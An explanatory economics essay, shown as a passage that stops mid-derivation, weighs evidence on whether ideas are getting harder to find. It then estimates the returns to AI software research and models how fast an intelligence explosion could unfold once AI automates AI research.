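If a fixed team of researchers raises corn yields by the same number of bushels every year, its productivity is constant when measured in bushels but falling when measured by the growth rate of yields. This is the case where β equals 1. People who say that ideas are getting harder to find compare β with 0, while people who look at the same yields and disagree compare it with 1.

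In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues switch between the two standards, using percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and colleagues justify the different measure for medicine on the grounds that life expectancy rises in a straight line, but crop yields do too. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers pick whichever unit makes past progress look steady, any increase in effort will automatically appear as a fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues had already conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

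Whether measured research productivity rises or falls can depend on the unit. Guzey and colleagues calculate that chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. With 18 times the researchers, transistors added per researcher rose about 64,000-fold. This is consistent with the 18-fold fall in productivity measured as proportional growth per researcher. If technology (A) rises by a factor of 1.16 million and β is 0.21, A^(−β) falls 18-fold and A^(1−β) rises 64,000-fold. A forecaster who uses the full equation gets the same projection whichever measure is reported.

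Corn yield gains per researcher fell even when measured in bushels rather than percentages, because the yearly gain in bushels stayed roughly constant while research effort rose at least fivefold. This implies a β above 1. With yields growing about 1.5% a year, β is roughly 4 using the broad count of research and between 6 and 7 using the narrow one. Guzey and colleagues point out that American TFP also rose in nearly a straight line from 1950 to 2014, and research effort multiplied over those years too.

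The productivity of medical research is harder to measure, because nobody knows whether raising life expectancy from 50 to 51 represents as much progress as raising it from 80 to 81. The risk of death rises steeply with age, so the second gain may take more ideas. Guzey and colleagues show that if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

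### Progress that the output series misses

TFP is a much weaker measure of technology than transistor counts or crop yields. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Guzey and colleagues note that in those years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Free products make TFP even less reliable. When Wikipedia displaced printed encyclopedias, recorded sales fell although readers had far more to read.

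Bloom and colleagues answer that measurement error would have to be enormous to overturn their conclusion. Research effort in their data doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often, which is implausible. If the statistics missed a fixed amount of growth every year, research productivity would still have fallen.

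This is a good defence of the claim that β is above 0, but not of any particular value. In an economy where research effort grows 4% a year and measured technology grows 1.3%, the estimated β is 3.1. If the statistics miss one percentage point of technology growth every year, true growth is 2.3% and the true β is 1.7. Permanently doubling research effort then eventually raises technology by about 50%, compared with 25% if β were 3.1.

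### Whose research to count

Chipmakers also use ideas from university physics, chemistry and software research that their own budgets don't cover. Bloom and colleagues treat such spillovers as part of research productivity. They argue that omitting this outside research distorts the productivity trend only if it grew at a different rate from the research they counted.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that half of the effort behind chip progress in 1971 came from outside the industry. If the outside half grew only threefold while the industry's own effort grew 18-fold, total effort grew 10.5-fold and β is 0.16. If the outside half grew 50-fold, total effort grew 34-fold and β is 0.23. Both values of β are close to the baseline of 0.19, but the returns to research would be 6.4 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

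Measures of research effort can also count too much. Only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, according to Guzey and colleagues, so a large part of its research budget had other aims. The narrow definition in Bloom and colleagues' own table corrects for this and reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research went to uses such as solar cells and sensors, that talented people left for software, and that ageing companies became bureaucratic. Under those assumptions, chip ideas became twice as easy to find. But these three adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

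The Intel-only result is also open to doubt, because a single young company represents a field poorly. Intel started in 1968, so its research budget was bound to grow much faster than the industry's. A writer on the blog Nintil asks whether ideas got harder to find or some companies just got worse at finding them.

### Counting ideas directly

All these estimates infer the number of ideas from growth. If a better seed exists but farmers don't buy it, yields stagnate and seed research appears to have become less productive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using patents as a direct count of ideas. They ask separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

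Fort and colleagues matched American patents to Census records on almost all private employers outside farming, from 1977 to 2021. Their data on research spending come from official surveys, which are skewed towards large manufacturers, so they also measured effort by the payroll of research laboratories, of professional and management offices, and of whole firms. They adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than wages, so a better-paid researcher counts as more effort. This makes measured effort grow faster, which works against their conclusion.

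Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their late-1970s level by the 2010s, but they fell among publicly listed firms, on which much earlier work relied. The difference matters because manufacturers' share of patents dropped from over 70% to 30%, and listed firms' share dropped from 63% to 55%.

Fort and colleagues next compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase yielded 4.6% more. They also looked for a decline in patenting that research effort couldn't explain. They found a statistically significant decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test, but one of those two is the most direct version, which compares the number of patents with research spending.

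The link between patents and growth didn't weaken either. In the first five-year period, a 10-percentage-point increase in the growth of a firm's patent stock was associated with 1.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker. In the last period, from 2012 to 2017, it was associated with 3.7 points more. Instead, the sales growth that patents and employment couldn't explain fell. Among patenting firms, it was 8 percentage points from 2002 to 2007, −3 from 2007 to 2012, and −1 from 2012 to 2017.

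Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas, for example because large companies are better at keeping rivals out. An article in Asterisk blames markets more broadly, citing Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its old pace while less productive firms gained market share. If that is right, the economy's ability to reward good ideas declined, rather than laboratories' ability to produce them.

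### What the patent evidence would change in the equation

Patents per dollar are an absolute measure, like bushels per researcher. If A is the stock of patents and λ is 1, a constant number of patents per unit of research means β is 1, not 0, and a rising number means β is below 1. For example, if the stock had quadrupled while patents per dollar rose 1.5-fold, β would be about 0.7. The findings therefore count against fishing-out, at least in patents, but are compatible with semi-endogenous growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can bring more patents each year without raising the growth rate of the patent stock.

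The larger change concerns what happens after invention. Their work suggests replacing the single equation with two, one for the production of ideas and one for their effect on output:

growth of productivity = μ × growth of ideas + other influences

Here μ is the extra productivity growth that comes with 1% more ideas. If the other influences worsen over time, the single equation gives too high an estimate of β, as it does with red tape. Suppose that worsening market conditions reduce the growth obtained from a given amount of research by 1% a year. In the economy where effort grows 4% and technology 1.3%, only three of the four points of effort growth then offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and β falls from 3.1 to 2.3. A tenfold jump in research effort would eventually make technology 2.7 times as advanced as it would otherwise be, instead of 2.1 times.

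That makes automated research look more powerful in the laboratory, but not necessarily in the economy. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the think tank Economic Innovation Group points out that adding many AI researchers is the obvious remedy only if falling gains per researcher are what holds growth back. If firms struggle to turn inventions into sales, they will struggle with the extra inventions too.

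All this assumes that a patent represents about as much progress now as in 1977. But an invention that improves a product by 1% can get a patent as easily as one that improves it by 10%. If the typical patent now represents less progress, patents per researcher could have risen while progress per researcher fell. *Asterisk* reports that Fort and colleagues found, in an earlier draft, a decline in the stock-market value of the average patent, though the article interprets this as another sign of failing markets.

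Fort and colleagues try to rule out the possibility that patents came to represent smaller advances. They use two measures of quality: citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged in the middle of the period and then dropped back. But citations can rise just because there are more later patents to make them, and the breakthrough measure subtracts each year's average, so it can't detect a decline that affects all patents equally. The steady link with sales is better evidence, but it is a correlation, and a firm whose products are selling well may simply patent more. The patent data weaken the case for a β as high as 3.1 but don't provide an alternative estimate.

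### Whether the effort caused the progress

Two series that both rise for decades will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. A new opportunity can also raise both research spending and progress. The personal computer made electronics research more productive and attracted money to it, and an analyst who sees only the totals will credit the money with all of the progress. Richer countries also spend more on research partly because they are richer. Fort and colleagues compare each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms but not the effect of a good idea that leads a firm to spend more and patent more in the same year.

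Measuring the effect of research effort requires changes in funding that are unrelated to how promising the research is. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small firms ranked on either side of the cut-off for US Department of Energy research grants. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and also increased its patenting and revenue.

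Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022) studied grants from the same department in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. Some American states add their own money to a federal grant, so similar projects receive different amounts depending on the firm's state. Myers and Lanahan estimate that for every patent the grant recipients produced, others who benefited from the research produced three more, so counting only the recipients' patents would have missed three quarters of the effect.

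Both studies support the premise that more research effort brings more invention. Neither estimates β, which describes how the effect of effort changes as technology advances. Estimating β this way would require similar funding experiments in the same field at widely separated times.

### Measurement errors and their effect on β

When growth is steady, β equals λ times the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Overestimating the growth of effort therefore makes the estimate of β too high, and overestimating the growth of technology makes it too low.

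| Error | Estimated β is |
|---|---|
| Adjusting budgets for consumer prices when researchers' wages rise faster, if effort means a headcount | too high |
| Missing early research, for example by firms that later closed | too high |
| Counting research with other aims, if its share is growing | too high |
| Ignoring a decline in the average ability of researchers | too high |
| Leaving out contributors whose effort grew faster than the effort counted | too low |
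| Leaving out contributors whose effort grew more slowly | too high |
| Using an output series that misses part of progress, such as free products | too high |
| Blaming harder ideas for growing obstacles to adoption | too high |
| Crediting research with growth that came from schooling or better allocation of workers | too low |
| Counting patents that each represent less and less progress | too low |
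| Crediting effort with progress that came from a new opportunity | too low |
| Setting λ to 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work | too high, but r is unaffected |

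## Estimating the returns to research on AI software

Software progress in AI means getting the same result from less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports Hernandez and Brown's finding that, between 2012 and 2019, better methods cut by 97.7% the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. The technology level A therefore rose about 44-fold.

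Estimating r, the returns to research, works the same way for software as for chips or corn, but for software the most important question is whether r is above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, even though the amount of research keeps growing.

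### Training a model and running it

Developers use computing power first to train a model and then to run it, and efficiency can improve at either stage. If running a model takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The threshold of 1 is based on this relationship. Most estimates of r use training efficiency because records of it go back further. Training efficiency gives the same threshold only if doubling it also doubles the amount of research AI can do, which nobody has established.

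Developers can also trade efficiency in training for efficiency in running a model. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the output of a larger one (distillation), so that it needs less computing power to run at the same level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting the computing power needed to run a model to a tenth takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much for training.

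### Estimating r from published papers

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways. In the first, they measured research effort by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They selected papers on deep learning that also dealt with language or computer vision. A paper count gives productive researchers more weight than a headcount would. For progress, they had only an average growth rate for each field, not a figure for each year.

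They then used a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the data. The central estimate of r was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09).

The estimates of λ are above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic, but a single average trend is better evidence about r than about λ alone. Paper counts also miss people who train models without publishing. If their number grew faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower than these estimates.

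### Estimating r from laboratory growth rates

Ho and Whitfill's other method uses the growth of frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI, since late 2022. If software improves at a constant rate, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

They measured growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. A rate of 1.1 log points a year means that a quantity triples each year, since e^1.1 is about 3. Their inputs were:

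| Quantity | Log points a year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Spending on computing power | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

Research effort combines the last two rows, weighted by how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, a company's spending on an input is proportional to that contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which gives computing power a share of 59%. Counting only research staff but including their shares in the company, along with a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used 0.67, the average of the two:

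r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Raising the computing share from 59% to 75% only lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93. The growth of computing power matters slightly more. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. With the other numbers unchanged, threefold growth gives an r of 1.08 and fourfold growth gives 0.91, a small difference but enough to move r across the threshold.

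The r of 0.96 also comes from a period when staff and computing power grew together. If computing power stopped growing and experiments still needed it, the returns to adding AI researchers alone would be lower.

### The estimates side by side

Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, where program ratings track progress over time instead of giving a single average. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) put r at 1.2 using data from computer vision. Tadepalli compares these published values with a new estimate, which divides a blend of running and training efficiency by the growth of laboratory staff alone.

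| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | growth of laboratories | 0.96 | none given |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | growth of laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

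Only the range for language-model papers lies entirely above 1, and no range lies entirely below it. The chess estimate has the best data on progress but comes from a field very different from language models. The two computer vision estimates cover the same field, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Why the rate of efficiency progress is the weakest number

Companies know their headcounts and budgets, but nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from how much computing power different models needed to reach the same result, and their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

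Tadepalli tested how much the rate of efficiency progress matters by drawing 200,000 combinations of six uncertain inputs. For acceleration to sustain itself, the model also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Acceleration sustained itself in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

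The most widely used rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to over 200 test results for language models built between 2012 and 2023, separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is 1.04 log points a year. With the research growth of 1.15 used above, r would be 0.90, and the interval alone would allow values from 0.5 to 1.4.

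These results come from published models, so Ho and colleagues couldn't vary one thing at a time. Developers with larger budgets may have used better methods, which makes the effects of spending and methods hard to separate. Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Retraining old models to find the source of the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the eight-month halving time implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to reach the same accuracy.

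Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a higher figure, 21.7, because some improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for methods the experiments didn't cover, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

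Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. To reach an easy accuracy target, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power. To reach a harder one, it needed about a twenty-ninth. Extending the two trends to the training budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

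| Change | Gain at 2023 training budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. The total gain of 3,360-fold works out to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier study. A developer with a very small budget may have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the improvement in hardware.

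The 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond these experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. A small error in either trend would considerably change the estimate of a 352-fold gain, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two designs. The experiments are more convincing as evidence that scale matters than as a measurement of the total gain.

### How dependence on scale distorts r

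If a method helps large models more than small ones, efficiency can appear to rise without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models that use identical methods and ever larger training budgets. Their efficiency advantage grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM with the same budget, but stays at twofold when measured against a standard Transformer. With research growth of 1.15, the 63% would add 0.42 to r even though the methods had not changed.

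Counting only the 2.6-fold gain, which is 0.09 log points a year over 11 years, would put r at 0.08. That estimate wrongly leaves out future inventions like the Transformer. A developer with a large fixed stock of chips would still benefit from the next one, and would get its full value at that scale straight away. A fixed stock rules out only the extra gain that old inventions produce as budgets grow.

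Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about forecasts that estimate AI capability by multiplying software efficiency by the computing power used for training. In the extreme case they consider, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to use them. Automated research could then produce many excellent methods that stay unused until companies build more data centres.

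### Measuring efficiency from prices

Running efficiency is harder to observe than training efficiency, because companies rarely publish how much computing power a model uses to answer a question. They do publish prices, which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used in *The Price of Progress* to estimate how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) it used on the test by the price per token.

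Among models with the best available combination of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, so its interval was wide enough to include no progress.

Some of that fall came from lower profit margins. To reduce this effect, the study used open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices near cost. Their costs fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions. Without the effect of cheaper hardware, the fall was 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold. With research growth of 1.15, r would be 1.02.

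This estimate measures the right kind of efficiency, but it depends heavily on which models and scores it includes. When the study included all open-weight models rather than only the best-value ones, hardware-adjusted efficiency on the science questions fell slightly. Before adjustment, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

### What to remove from a 13-fold fall in cost

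A larger study of prices, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found an even faster decline. It estimates that the cost of a given score has fallen 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, since 2023. The study covers five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the work, gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. Its cost fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

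A 13-fold annual fall in prices is 2.56 log points. A forecaster who treated all of it as software progress would get an r of 2.2, so it's important to exclude other causes of the fall.

The effect of cheaper hardware is the easiest to remove. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves 8.7-fold, which still gives an r of 1.9. Hardware may contribute more than this, because running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. In the year to November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Chip prices may also poorly reflect what companies pay to use the chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite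 directions during 2026.

Profit margins are harder to remove. The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that score first becomes possible, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, the later rate is closer to the change in companies' actual costs. Removing the 49% hardware improvement from that rate leaves 3.2-fold a year, the same as the open-weight estimate. But hardware would account for 2.6-fold of the 4.7-fold decline if performance per dollar for running agents outpaced raw computing by as much as total capacity did. Software would then account for only 1.8-fold, and r would be about 0.5.

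Even the remainder includes savings that came from extra training. Training a small model on a larger one's output lowers the price of reaching a given score, but part of the saving comes from computing power used earlier.

The table applies the same research growth of 1.15 log points a year to each measurement. Research effort grew at different rates in the periods these studies cover, so the seven values in the last column show how sensitive r is to the efficiency rate and aren't competing estimates.

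| Measurement | Yearly gain | Log points | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, published results, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Training, retrained models, all gains | 2.1-fold | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Training, retrained models, gains independent of scale | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Running, open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Running, Epoch AI, nothing removed | 13-fold | 2.56 | 2.2 |
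| Running, Epoch AI, hardware removed | 8.7-fold | 2.17 | 1.9 |
| Running, Epoch AI, scores two years old, hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 1.15 | 1.0 |

### Common errors in estimates of r

One error is to count only a laboratory's own research, because AI companies, like chipmakers, also use outside ideas. Language models, for example, rely on a technique from computer vision called residual connections, which pass information around a network's layers. Tadepalli puts growth in research and engineering staff across the whole sector at about 23% a year, far below the rate at the leading companies. If a third of the effort behind a laboratory's progress came from outside and grew at that rate, total effort would grow 0.84 log points a year and r would be 1.3 instead of 0.96. The correction would be smaller if outside ideas rarely work at the scale of the largest models.

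Another error is to assume, as the simple division does, that software has improved at a constant rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up. Ho and Berg estimate that they were worth a tenfold increase in training computing power, although they cost much more to run. When progress accelerates, research effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the division underestimates r. If the growth rate of software were rising 10% a year and β were 1, the true r would be 1.04, not 0.96. If progress were slowing, the division would overestimate r.

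Extrapolating far beyond the observed data may be the most serious error. These estimates come from years when staff roughly doubled and computing power roughly quadrupled. An intelligence explosion could multiply the number of AI researchers by thousands in a similar time. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some ideas depend on earlier ones.

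The equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The historical data can't test that assumption, because no laboratory has tried to replace its best researchers with a vast number of weaker ones.

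## Adding the feedback when AI does the research

In the idea production function, research effort can grow as researchers are added, but it doesn't depend on the technology level. When AI does the research on AI, effort does depend on the technology level, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

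Progress might not accelerate even if every machine designs a better successor. If the machines have abilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each improvement half as large as the last, none reaches 2. Alternatively, the improvements might stay the same size but take longer and longer to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's argument fails if returns diminish or if some other input limits the feedback. Even fully automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find for AI researchers too.

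### Replacing researchers with AI

If AI systems do all the research on AI software with a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to A:

R = kA

The constant k depends on how many chips there are. Putting kA in place of R in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (kA)^λ A^(1−β) = c A^(1−β+λ)

where c = δk^λ is another constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c A^(λ−β)

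Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is 1, software keeps growing at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

In their 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used r in this way to test whether automated research would speed up or fizzle out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same test and finds the evidence inconclusive, but says r is plausibly high enough for hyperbolic growth.

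The idea of making research effort depend on A is older. Ord traces it to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, who applied it to chips. In 1985, Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI did the work behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computing speed would double the speed of the AI researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, computing speed would become infinite after four. In this example, β is 0.

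### Does research effort rise in proportion to A?

The threshold of 1 depends on R being proportional to A, which is reasonable if A measures running efficiency. If A measures training efficiency, Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that doesn't need this assumption. Growth accelerates when the strengths of two feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the first loop, existing knowledge affects how easily researchers make the next discovery, with a strength of 1−β. In the second, better software raises AI capabilities, which speed up research. The strength of the second loop is the product of the elasticities of those two effects.

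If a 1% rise in A adds 1% to research effort, the second loop has a strength of λ, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. If the same rise adds only 0.5% to effort, r has to exceed 2. If it adds 1.5%, perhaps because smarter researchers have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have, r only has to exceed 0.67. Predicting whether progress will accelerate therefore requires measuring both r and how much research the better software can do.

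Ord calls the version based on running efficiency a model of a "labour explosion", because it multiplies researchers without making them smarter. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI developers could also choose to work on intelligence whenever that was more useful.

### The running example

The following example starts when AI takes over all research on AI software. At that point, software is growing threefold a year (1.1 log points), and A is set to 1. The duplication parameter λ is 1, the stock of chips stays fixed, and research effort is proportional to A.

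If r is 1.2, β is 0.83, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 12%. The first doubling takes about 7 months, and each later one takes 0.89 times as long as the last. These times add up to about 65 months, so A becomes infinite in the equation after about 5.5 years. If r is 0.8, β is 1.25. The first doubling takes about 8 months, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

| Years after full automation | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
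|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 27 | 120 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 245 | 3 million |
| 5.5 | 39 | about 400 | infinite |

The three paths are close together for the first year. Since estimates of software efficiency can differ by a factor of ten or more, a year of data would probably not be enough to tell them apart. By the end of the third year, the highest figure is about 11 times the lowest.

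If r is above 1, the time until the equation reaches infinity is

T = 1/(g₀ (λ − β)) = 1/(g₀ λ (1 − 1/r))

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With g₀ at 1.1, this gives:

| r | Years to infinity if λ = 1 | Years to infinity if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

An r just above 1 produces an acceleration so slow that other changes would probably overtake it. The table also shows that the date of an explosion depends on λ, although the threshold doesn't. Data from periods of steady growth identify only the ratio of λ to β, so they are much less useful for predicting when an explosion would happen than whether it would.

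Chan and colleagues calculate a much faster acceleration than in the running example, where r is 1.2 and a tenfold rise in the pace of progress takes 4.9 years. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The pace of progress then rises tenfold in about 17 months, and the equation would reach infinity about two months later.

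Much of that speed comes from a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With the same r and first doubling time, the tenfold rise would take 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if it were 0.5.

### How to read a date of infinity

The date when the model's software efficiency becomes infinite is most useful as an upper limit on the dates of finite milestones. In the running example with an r of 1.2, efficiency grows 1,000-fold in 3.7 years, a million-fold in 4.9 years and a trillion-fold in 5.4 years. If the laws of physics or computation allow only a 1,000-fold improvement, the curve after 3.7 years is irrelevant, but the forecast up to that point could still be right.

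Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches such limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Progress could stay fast for a while afterwards. Suppose r drops from 1.2 to 0.8 when A reaches 1,000, at which point software is growing 3.5 log points a year. Growth then slows, but software still improves another 12-fold in the following year, which is four times the improvement in a year at the original pace.

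The infinity also depends on treating progress as continuous. In practice, AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that whether A can become infinite depends on it. If each round takes at least a week, for example, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. A then stays finite at every date, however large the improvement in each round, although it can still outgrow any exponential.

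Reaching infinity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough that an endless series of them fits into a finite time. Rounds of ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all fit within one year, but the total length of rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on grows without limit. Ord considers it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening the rounds indefinitely.

This gives a rough idea of when the running example becomes doubtful. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes less than three months from about 3.3 years onwards, when A is about 256. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can already take three months or more. To stay on the curve, developers would need shorter training runs, larger gains from each run, or ways to improve existing models without training new ones.

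### Large gains with r below 1

If r is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can't keep accelerating on its own, but a large burst of progress is still possible.

The running example assumes that progress continues at its old pace when AI takes over, but AI could add far more researchers than it replaces. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from the number of tokens a developer's chips can produce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

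Suppose the takeover raised research effort tenfold overnight, far less than these numbers imply. With an r of 0.8 and a λ of 1, software would improve about 200-fold in the first year and 65,000-fold in 5.5 years. Without the jump, it would improve 39-fold in the same 5.5 years. Growth would slow throughout that time. The burst would be smaller if AI took over gradually, or if the new researchers duplicated one another's work. With a λ of 0.5, ten times the effort would make progress only 3.2 times as fast.

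The other omission is growth in the number of chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that computing power will probably keep growing, which makes a model with a fixed stock conservative in that respect. If computing power grows at a rate n and software at a rate g, the research effort of AI systems grows at n + g. On a balanced growth path, software grows r times as fast as effort, so

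g = r(n + g), which gives g = rn/(1 − r)

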